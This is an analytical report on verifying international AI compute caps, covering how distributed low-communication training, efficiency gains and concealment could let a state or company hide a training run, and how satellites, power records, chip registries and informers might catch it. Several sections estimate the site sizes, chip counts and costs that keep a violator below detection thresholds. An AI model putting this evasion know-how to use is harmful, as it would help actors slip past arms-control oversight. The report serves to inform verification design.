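However, the ratings are judgments, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely investigated active concealment. The figures for underwater sites are calculations, as are those given here for smelters and tunnels. Evidence from real AI data centers comes almost entirely from sites whose owners made little effort to hide them. The smugglers and bitcoin miners did hide their activities, but none of them was a state concealing a single large cluster.

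No public test has pitted searchers against someone trying to hide a cluster. A government could run one without any AI chips, by installing electric heaters and cooling equipment in a factory and asking a separate team to find the site. Intelligence agencies may have done something similar in secret.

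## Does splitting or shrinking a training run defeat detection?

Someone who can't hide 100,000 chips in one place could split the training run among many small sites, or wait until better methods produce an equally capable model with less computation. Either approach can bring every site below the roughly 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect a cluster.

### How separate sites can train one model

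In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

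Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. In the usual version, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The sites then average their changes, and all of them start the next round from the same updated model:

change at one site = weights at the end of the round − weights at the start

new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change across sites

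The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. According to Epoch AI, its developers let each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Sites can also send less data in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. That averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stores the changes it left out and adds most of them to the next round.

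The main drawback is that copies trained separately drift apart. Epoch AI says that going from one site to eight costs as much quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, then:

extra computation needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

This gives a factor of about 1.8 for 20 sites and 6 for 10,000, though nobody has tested it at 10,000.

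Slow connections also force a choice between speed and quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) includes tests of ordinary DiLoCo on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) at eight sites. At 100 megabits per second, the chips spent 36% of their time computing when the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 85% when they exchanged them every 1,000 steps. But the less frequent exchange raised perplexity, where lower is better, from 18.7 to 28.2. Researchers are trying to reduce such losses. In *SPICE* (2026), for example, each site sends fewer numbers to more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of sites grows.

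### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest completed run of this kind as of early December 2026. The table compares it with two earlier runs, using figures from Lidin and colleagues and Epoch AI. The training compute figure for Consilience is six times its parameters times its tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Sites at once | Computation | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
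| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 82% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | none given | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | none given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a normal cluster on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Covenant-72B's newer training data could have made up for some of the quality lost by splitting the run. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thinks people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

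The 94.5% figure may also be too high for the stated connection speed. With the published settings, one compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so each of 20 sites would have to download about 38 gigabytes per round. That takes ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, but Lidin and colleagues report only 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The connections may have been faster than stated, for instance if the limit was 500 megabytes per second. At 500 megabits per second, the chips would have spent roughly 60–65% of their time computing, which would slow a hidden run but not prevent it.

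Training Covenant-72B took nearly half the computation that MIRI's proposal would allow for a training run. An average of 17 sites contributed at a time, and the published settings imply that the run took about 80 days. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, just above MIRI's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster.

Larger runs may follow. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on the same network, but nobody seems to have published a result. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest AI models. In December 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs, and Epoch AI doubted they would catch up this decade.

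That forecast depends mainly on how many chips volunteers and small companies could pool, so it is less reassuring about a state or a large company that already owns the chips. Kryś and colleagues call the first case "decentralised" training, where a community contributes the chips, and the second "distributed" training, where a run simply spans several clusters. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes new equipment that large companies are developing for distributed training across regions. But splitting a run doesn't hide it if each site is still large enough for satellites to find.

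### What a hidden network would cost

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates what it would take to break a compute cap with sites that each stay within MIRI's 16-H100 limit. Rahman, who works at MIRI, assumes a well-funded developer, ordinary 100-megabit connections and up to 740 days for training. Inspectors are actively searching throughout. A simulator calculates how much the split run achieves compared with a single cluster:

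useful computation = operations performed × exchange factor × compression factor × divergence factor

The exchange factor accounts for the long gaps between exchanges, which usually cause a loss of 2–10%. Compression causes a loss of about 1%. The divergence factor covers the loss from averaging many separately trained copies and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. A fourth factor applies if the model is too large for one site and has to span several.

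| Useful computation | Sites | Chips | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Computation for an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

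The GH200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and the A100 is an older chip. The last column is lower than the first for the larger runs because each site has limited memory. The developer therefore has to train a smaller model on far more text than is ideal, and much of the extra computation adds little. Rahman notes that the gap between the columns overstates the harm when the amount of text is only modestly above the ideal, because developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to run.

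These costs are for runs of about two years, and faster runs would cost more. Finishing 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take roughly 18 sites and $15 million, judging by the efficiencies in the table. Rahman says the configurations would exceed the relevant caps by wide margins even in six months. That isn't true of the two-site network, which would reach only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

At the top of the table, splitting a run this finely takes almost 40 times as many H100s as a single cluster would need, apparently because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The efficiency column doesn't include this waiting. A single cluster could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days with about 2,000 H100s, assuming 8-bit training at 40% utilization, which matches Rahman's smaller configurations.

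A violator therefore has no reason to keep splitting a run once each site is too small for searchers to detect. Those 2,000 H100s would draw about 2.8 MW in one building, well below the size satellites can detect. For a larger run, a few dozen medium-sized sites might be enough to avoid detection. A one-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 110 MW at a single site. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, splitting it among 40 sites would roughly double the computation, so each site would need between 5 and 6 MW. Satellites would probably miss most of them, even though this run would reach the loosest of the proposed caps. But the violator would have to obtain about 160,000 H100s instead of 79,000.

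Faster connections also greatly reduce the violator's costs. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. A strict limit on internet speeds would therefore work in principle, but Rahman rejects it because it would burden everyone else and because a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a good connection.

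The estimates for smaller configurations are more believable than those for larger ones, because Rahman fitted the simulator's main factors to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to thousands of sites. The estimates also assume that the developer has enough good training text, which could run to tens of trillions of tokens for the largest runs. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can exceed every proposed cap and match current frontier models is too broad for these results, since the largest run in the paper is 10²⁶ FLOP and two of the proposals set their strict limit at 10²⁷. The results support a narrower claim, that someone could break MIRI's much lower cap with very little hardware.

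### More sites, more purchases and more people

A site with 16 H100s fits in a few server cabinets, so nobody would notice it from outside. But each additional site needs its own lease, power supply, internet connection and maintenance. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the two-site network, with 32 chips, would have about 11 interruptions in two years, while the largest network, with 75,296 chips at 4,706 sites, would have about 36 a day.

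If searchers had a 1% chance of finding each site, independent of the others, their chance of finding at least one would be 2% with two sites, 29% with 34, and almost 100% with 625. But MIRI points out that the owner of a single small site could deny doing anything forbidden, so inspectors who found one would still have to prove that it belonged to a network.

MIRI argues that some technician would reveal the run, but it assumes tens of thousands of sites. In a later paper, Rahman estimates that far fewer would be enough, and that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two. Whistleblower rewards are therefore most promising against large networks and offer little protection at the cap MIRI proposes. Rahman rates them as highly effective against private groups but not against states. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip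 exports, and Rahman suggests a similar program for illegal training runs.

Forensic accounting might catch a network through its purchases. Banks already look for people who break a large payment into amounts too small to trigger a report, and Rahman proposes auditing suspicious buyers of AI hardware in a similar way. This should work reasonably well against a private company that has to buy $441 million of equipment. A $1.6 million purchase would be much harder to notice, since many ordinary businesses could afford one.

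Rahman also proposes changing MIRI's registration rule, which originally counted only computing speed. Under that rule, an owner could put 50 A100s at one site and stay just below the speed of 16 H100s, but with 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 1,280. The extra memory lets each site hold a larger model. MIRI has therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to its definition of a covered cluster.

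Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In an earlier summary, MIRI said the cost would nearly double for frontier-scale models. In either case, the limit would not affect the cheapest violation of MIRI's cap, because the two-site network in the table uses 16 H100s per site, which have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

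Rahman considers a chip registry with location checks the strongest defense, rating it highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Splitting a run defeats satellite detection, but it takes more chips than running it in one cluster, which makes chip accounting somewhat easier. Inspections could also help, since records at one site might lead to the others. But Rahman warns that runs using newer training methods can continue after losing some sites, so inspectors should visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

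A registry of AI chips would also leave out consumer graphics cards. Chutes, a company that builds AI services on a blockchain network, says it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on gaming cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). A run at that price would use far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis but expect low-communication training to make these cards more useful to violators.

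### Needing less computation

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer FLOP. Rahman, like Scher and colleagues, uses an estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training, triples every year. Other estimates are far higher, up to 16–60 times a year, probably in part because researchers measure different things. A developer who is catching up can learn from the outputs of an existing model, so the compute needed to match an old result may fall much faster than the compute needed to produce a new one. The rate for catching up may also be the better measure for a compute cap, because a violator could be trying to reproduce something others have already built.

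The next table shows what happens to a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The power figures assume a 100-day run on H100s, as in the first section.

| Time from now | Computation if efficiency triples each year | Power | Computation if it improves tenfold each year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 MW |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 MW |
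| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.4 MW |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 MW | 10²³ FLOP | 0.04 MW |

The run falls below the detectable size of 10 MW after about 15 months at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster rate. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, the run would take only 2.4 × 10²² FLOP after three years, which 16 H100s could complete in about six weeks.

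Computing speed per dollar also improves, by 1.37 times a year according to Rahman, or about 2.6 times over three years. Together with a yearly tripling of training efficiency, this would reduce the cost of the chips for the run in the table from about $900 million to $13 million over those three years. If chip tracking works, though, a violator might have only chips bought before the agreement and wouldn't benefit from newer ones. Better training methods are harder to withhold, because they can spread through published papers and run on old chips.

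### After the main training run

Post-training is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the work can go into generating attempts, and the sites that generate them don't have to exchange updates with each other. They receive a recent copy of the model and send back text. Epoch AI says the copy can often be two to five updates out of date.

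INTELLECT-2, the largest such run that Epoch AI had found by December 2025, used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as training. Only the training, a fifth of the total, had to run on closely linked chips.

Generating attempts is a form of inference, so the power and traffic methods are less effective against it. A meter probably wouldn't detect the regular rhythm of training at sites that do this work. A company could also do it on declared chips that supposedly answer customers' questions, leaving a much smaller cluster to hide.

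A violator could also skip pretraining by starting from a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's lower cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training is meant to cover this case. But a run at that cap needs only about 29 H100s for 100 days, and spreading the inference across several sites would make each site smaller.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

A monitoring body could lower the cap as training becomes more efficient. Even at the slower rate, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ within three years to keep covering the result in the table. Searchers would then have to find clusters of 1.5 MW instead of 40 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more people could afford to break a lower cap, which makes enforcement more expensive.

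Governments could instead try to slow efficiency gains by restricting AI research. After corresponding with the researchers behind MIRI's proposal, Rahman assumes that efficiency under such an agreement would improve by 50% a year rather than tripling. At that rate, the result in the table would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, and a 100-day run would draw about 12 MW, which satellites could still detect. The 50% figure is an assumption, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

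Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. A developer who expects much better methods and chips next year has little reason to start a two-year run now. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

longest sensible run in years = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of training efficiency + growth rate of spending)

The answer is about four and a half months at today's rates and 740 days under the restricted rates, which explains the time limit in Rahman's estimates. A violator who spread the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run over 740 days would need only about 1.6 MW, almost the same as for a 100-day run without research restrictions. But searchers and potential informers would have two years to expose the run.

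Research restrictions would also create a need to detect secret research. A team could test better training methods on a few dozen chips, far fewer than a full run needs. If it succeeded and published nothing, searchers would no longer know how small a cluster they had to look for.

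## How reliable is detection when the methods are combined?

Nobody has measured how often any of these methods finds a hidden AI cluster, alone or combined with others. Scher sorts 28 verification mechanisms by priority, but does so by informally weighing costs and benefits. The ratings in the table are therefore judgments. They follow Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings except where the evidence on individual methods supports a different rating.

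The first rating in each cell is for an undeclared cluster whose owner does not try to hide it. The second is for one that a government hides on its own territory, using chips it bought before anyone tracked sales. "High" means searchers would find more than half of such clusters within a year, "some" means 10–50%, and "low" means under 10%.

| Method | 100 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
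|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | low / low | low / low | some / low | high / some |
| Aircraft and drones | low / low | some / low | some / low | high / low |
| Electricity records | low / low | some / low | some / low | high / low |
| Counting existing chips | low / low | low / low | low / low | some / low |
| Network traffic | low / low | low / low | low / low | low / low |
| Insiders, interviews and spies | low / low | some / low | high / some | high / some |
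| Purchases, permits and other records | low / low | some / low | high / low | high / some |
| Intercepted messages | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| All methods together | low / low | some / low | high / some | high / high |

The table rates satellites lower than Koopmanschap and Barten do for detecting a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, because searchers often don't know where to look. It also rates aircraft and electricity records lower than they do for detecting a concealed cluster of 100,000, because using either requires the government's permission.

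The last rating, for a concealed cluster of 100,000, is the most debatable. It assumes that satellites, people and records each have a fair chance of finding the site and that the owner can't defeat all three with the same method.

### Combining three methods

Suppose three methods each find half of all hidden sites, and whether one succeeds has no bearing on the others. Then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 87.5%

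The weak point in combining the methods is the assumption that they are independent. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, which is reasonable for a cluster in a warehouse. But if the cluster is at a chemical plant, the plant's own cooling towers and electricity use can disguise it in photographs, thermal images and power records at the same time.

Suppose half of all owners are careless and half are careful, and each method finds 90% of the careless owners' sites and 10% of the careful owners' sites, or 50% overall. Three methods together would find 99.9% of the careless owners' sites but only 27% of the careful owners' sites. That is about 64% overall, compared with 87.5% if each method were equally likely to find either group's sites. Almost all the missed sites would belong to careful owners, the people searchers most need to catch. At 10% each,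 it would take 22 independent methods to find 90% of the careful owners' sites.

Adding a different kind of evidence helps more than adding another sensor. A cluster in a chemical plant still needs chips and technicians, which the plant's cooling towers don't hide. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding from one method can expose the owner to another. For example, someone who builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and its staff could talk. Baker and colleagues expect most forms of hiding to cost more and involve more accomplices than building openly.

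The owner also chooses where to hide the cluster. If searchers would find 95% of clusters in factories, 90% of those underground and 40% of those in classified government data centers, a well-informed violator would choose a classified data center. The chance of detection would then be 40%, however good the search is elsewhere. Baker and colleagues similarly consider verification as a whole only about as strong as its weakest part. They add that a violator might combine small violations, such as a modest hidden site and some unreported use of declared chips. That could be easier or harder to catch than one large violation.

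### Sorting out false alarms

Suppose there are 3 hidden clusters among 30,000 candidate buildings. The 30,000 figure is the upper end of the 2023 estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW, so it leaves out the hotels, factories and cold stores that can look similar. A test that wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites produces about 300 false leads. Even if it finds all three clusters, only about 1 in 100 flagged sites is a real violation.

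Inspectors could not quickly visit all 300 sites under an agreement like past ones. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, according to Baker, so 300 visits would take 11 to 30 years. Searchers would have to narrow the list first. Baker describes the same strategy in nuclear inspections, which use cheap but error-prone methods to choose suspect sites and expensive, reliable ones to check them. He compares it to testing pooled samples for a disease before testing individuals.

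Combining methods can reduce false alarms only if searchers require several of them to agree. The next table assumes three independent tests that each find 50% of hidden clusters and wrongly flag 1% of innocent sites.

| Rule for investigating a site | Share of hidden clusters found | False leads among 30,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags it | 87.5% | about 890 |
| At least two tests flag it | 50% | about 9 |
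| All three tests flag it | 12.5% | almost none |

The 87.5% figure therefore comes with nearly 900 false leads. Requiring two tests to agree makes the workload manageable, but the three tests together then find no more clusters than one would alone. False alarms aren't fully independent either, because a bitcoin mine can look like an AI cluster in both thermal images and electricity records. Agreement between those two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

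### Finding the cluster in time

A search with a 50% chance of finding a cluster within a year sounds moderately good. But if the chance is the same every day, then:

chance during the run = 1 − 0.5^(length of the run in days ÷ 365)

If a method finds half of undeclared clusters within a year, and its chance of finding one is the same each day, it has about a 17% chance of detecting a 100-day run before it ends. If inspectors need 60 days to confirm a suspicion and stop the run, they have to notice the cluster in its first 40 days, and the chance falls to about 7%. To have a 90% chance of finding a cluster within 100 days, they would need a method that finds 99.98% of such clusters within a year.

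The odds improve if searchers can find the site during construction. xAI took 122 days to set up its first Colossus cluster in an existing factory. Adding those days to the 100-day run raises the chance of detection from 17% to 34%, before allowing for confirmation. A slower run also gives searchers more time, and they have a 75% chance of detecting one that lasts 740 days.

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection is crude. A truck delivery or an angry employee can make detection much more likely in one week than in another. A site that has escaped notice for a year is also probably better hidden than average, which would make its chance of discovery lower in the second year than in the first.

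### Secret weapons programs

No country has a record of searching for hidden AI clusters, but several have searched for secret weapons programs. The periods below are approximate because governments and analysts disagree about when some of the work began.

| Program | Hidden for | What hid it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | early 1970s to 1989 | Civilian medical research as cover, and a treaty without inspections | A defector, ten years after a suspicious anthrax outbreak |
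| Iraqi uranium enrichment | early 1980s to 1991 | An old enrichment method that foreign analysts weren't looking for | Defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and forceful inspections |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 to 2002 | Halls below ground and a cover story | An Iranian dissident group, and probably Western intelligence before it |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 to 2007 | Plain outer walls around the reactor, and buried cooling pipes | Photographs from inside the building |
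| Fordow, Iran | 2006 to 2009 | Tunnels in a mountain on a military base | Western intelligence, by means it hasn't fully disclosed |

Searchers can miss an AI cluster if they look for the wrong technology, such as rows of chillers when the owner cools with river water. Foreign analysts made this mistake with Iraq, which they expected to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Iraq instead used large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center before the Gulf War, but they checked declared material and missed the secret work. In 1991, a defector described the magnets, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away.

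Syria built a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar without the cooling tower and heavy security that analysts expect. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was for until they saw photographs taken inside. Israel bombed the site in September 2007.

The Soviet program is the worst detection failure in the table. It employed tens of thousands of people, but having so many potential informers did not lead to early discovery in a country that could stop them from leaving. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western agencies suspected a violation, but they did not learn how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

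In most of these cases, a person supplied the decisive evidence. Baker finds a similar pattern at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has investigated undeclared nuclear sites in four countries. Tips from national intelligence agencies led it to the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war. Its routine inspections under the older agreements missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

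Stronger agreements, introduced after Iraq, let inspectors investigate suspected sites almost anywhere in a country. Baker knows of no major failure under them, but he calls them nearly untested because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while one applied. Ruling out hidden sites is still slow under these agreements. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries covered by both kinds of agreement.

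Even the quickest discovery in the table took about two years, long enough for seven 100-day training runs. Such delays mattered less for nuclear weapons because producing the material took even longer. Natanz became public more than three years before Iran announced that it had enriched uranium there, and Fordow more than two years before enrichment began. Baker reports that all the secret programs inspectors missed either ended or came to light before they produced a weapon.

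The historical record may also leave out programs that stayed hidden. Baker argues that few nuclear programs have stayed secret, because states usually want others to know they have the bomb and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones did. A state could use a secret AI model for research or hacking without announcing it, so there is less reason to expect the secret to come out.

### When the suspicion was wrong

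In August 1998, newspapers reported that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. Satellites had correctly detected a huge excavation. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited the site in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. Resolving this one suspicion took nine months. In that time, the owner of an undeclared cluster could have finished a 100-day training run and moved the chips.

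The mistake over Iraq had far worse consequences. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and had chemical and biological weapons. Their evidence included high-strength aluminum tubes. Most of the agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but they were for rockets. UN inspectors returned that November, made hundreds of visits and found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

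The agencies had several kinds of evidence that seemed to support each other. But analysts interpreted much of it under the same assumption, that Iraq was hiding weapons as it had before 1991. When inspectors found nothing, some officials took this as a sign of good concealment. A search for AI clusters could go wrong in the same way if analysts already believe that a rival is cheating. Having separate teams assess satellite images, purchases and informers' reports before comparing conclusions would reduce this risk.

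### Are AI clusters easier to find than nuclear sites?

Large clusters are in some respects easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. A plant with efficient centrifuges may need only about 100 kW to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, while 10,000 H100s draw about 14 MW. The electricity, cooling and transformers for a cluster that size are much harder to hide. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas uranium and the equipment for processing it come from many more places. A cluster of 100,000 chips also becomes outdated within a few years, so a state that wants to keep up has to keep buying new chips.

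Confirming a suspicion is harder, because Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the distinctive uranium particles that enrichment scatters. Those particles can stay on walls and floors long after the equipment is gone. IAEA inspectors found processed uranium in samples from three suspected Iranian sites, even though Iran denied that anything had happened there. If the owner of an AI cluster removes the chips before an inspection, inspectors may find empty racks and a large electricity connection, which would be suspicious but would not show that anyone had trained a model. The owner could also wipe the disks, which is even easier than moving the chips.

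There are also far more innocent data centers than innocent enrichment plants. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility secret, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. But a company with an undeclared data center may have forgotten to register it, misunderstood the rules, or kept its location quiet for security.

A chip registry could make such cases less ambiguous. In a 2005 study of nuclear weapons, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, said the main difficulty in finding undeclared stocks is knowing where to look. But if a treaty required a tag on every declared weapon, a single untagged weapon would prove a violation. Without tags, a state could claim that it had recently moved the weapon and not yet updated its records. Tags on AI chips would likewise help inspectors prove a violation once they had reached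 a suspicious building, but wouldn't help them find it.

### What the researchers disagree about

Baker and colleagues are the most optimistic about combining methods. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, with the others as backup. They treat satellite images, public records and inspections of suspected sites as useful supplements rather than as layers, because a skilled violator could evade them.

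The six layers offer less protection against hidden clusters than six independent layers would, because some can fail together. Meters and network devices can't monitor a chip that nobody has found, so those layers depend on chip tracing to keep chips from disappearing. Whistleblowers, interviews and recruited agents all depend on people inside the project, so a government can weaken all three by selecting loyal staff and isolating them on a guarded base. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. Their analysis is also limited to thousands of chips running for several months, which excludes the 290-chip clusters that matter under MIRI's cap.

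Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on chip tracking but also expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Although they design for the hardest opponent, a well-resourced state, they think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement soon with enough political will. This would require some cooperation from the inspected countries, and most of the technical methods they discuss need years of development.

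Koopmanschap and Barten are also confident about tracking new chips. They differ from Scher and Thiergart mainly in how much weight they give to existing chips and to caps that fall over time. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first. They say they can't estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method.

Researchers at MIRI are more hopeful about detecting training runs split across many sites, and consider it "highly unlikely" that such a run could stay secret from the combined methods. Rahman accepts that a determined state can evade any single method, but expects that combining them would restore searchers' ability to expose such a state. Neither MIRI nor Rahman calculates how much each method adds or how often one trick would defeat several methods.

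Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers are considering clusters of different sizes. A state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips but could easily hide 100, and none of these researchers clearly disputes either point. They disagree more about clusters of 1,000 to 100,000 chips, and especially about how many insiders would talk. The historical cases give some support to both sides, since insiders exposed several programs, but often years too late. Koopmanschap and Barten's warning seems the best supported for a state that already has its chips, while Scher and Thiergart's approach looks stronger for a state that still has to buy them.

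### How much certainty is enough?

Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence as an example of what a government might accept. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material from declared sites, but Baker finds no comparably thorough process for undeclared ones. American arms negotiators have often used a more flexible standard: whether they would discover a militarily significant violation early enough to respond.

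Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how much delay that standard can allow. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States took about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile to accuse it publicly. Five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100, compared with more than 1,500 intermediate-range missiles before the treaty. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, because the discovery probably came before Russia gained a substantial advantage. But a five-year delay would be far too long for detecting a 100-day training run.

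The certainty that deterrence requires depends on what a violator could gain and lose. If violators get the gain only when nobody catches them in time, then cheating stops being worthwhile when:

chance of detection in time > gain ÷ (gain + loss if caught)

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter a company whose executives would lose nine times as much from prison and confiscation as they could gain from cheating. A government might expect a decisive military advantage from a secret AI model and only mild sanctions if caught. If its potential gain is nine times its potential loss, deterring it takes a 90% chance of detection. These numbers assume that companies and governments weigh gains and losses rationally, which governments that feel threatened may not do. Even so, they suggest that a search too weak to stop a determined state could still deter most companies.

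Stronger penalties can make up for weaker detection, but only if the violator believes others will impose them. Governments may hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest gradual steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by closer inspection, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. Each step takes time, and a hidden training run can continue while governments argue. Baker and colleagues also suggest publishing some detection methods, so that experts can test them, and keeping others secret, so that a violator can't be sure what to avoid.

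Reassuring a rival is harder than deterring a company. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden cluster, and a search finds nothing. If the search would have found 87.5% of such clusters, the US estimate should fall to about 3%. If China is careful and the true detection rate is 27%, the estimate should fall only to about 15%. China would face the same problem when judging the United States. A government that thinks its rival may be cheating has more reason to cheat first.

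## How much continuing intelligence collection would reliable detection take?

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only for a few months. An owner who installed chips as quickly as xAI did in Memphis could start with an empty building on January 1 and finish a 100-day training run by mid-August. Searchers would therefore have to keep collecting intelligence for as long as a compute cap lasted. The amount needed depends mainly on the smallest cluster they want to find and on whether they are watching a foreign government or private firms.

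The IAEA's nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, give a sense of scale. In 2023, the IAEA carried out 3,136 field checks over 14,302 working days, ran 1,376 cameras and acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images. The agency has about 2,500 staff, including 350 inspectors, and a budget of €384 million, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Safeguards have usually taken a little under 40% of the budget, or roughly €150 million a year. That comes to about €48,000 per field check, including the supporting laboratories and analysts.

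### The work at each size

The table estimates a year's work for a worldwide search. The site counts are rough assumptions because nobody has counted all the data centers and other buildings that use similar amounts of electricity. The estimate also assumes that initial checks wrongly flag 3% of sites a year, about what three independent tests would produce if each wrongly flagged 1%. It assumes that a visit costs as much as an average IAEA field check.

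| Smallest cluster to find | Places to watch | Most useful evidence | Follow-up visits | Cost of visits | Known chips to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2,000 | Satellite images, power lines | 60 | €3 million | 1,600 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Satellite images, utility records, equipment orders | 300 | €14 million | 16,000 |
| 1 MW | 150,000 | Utility records, equipment orders, informers | 4,500 | €215 million | 160,000 |
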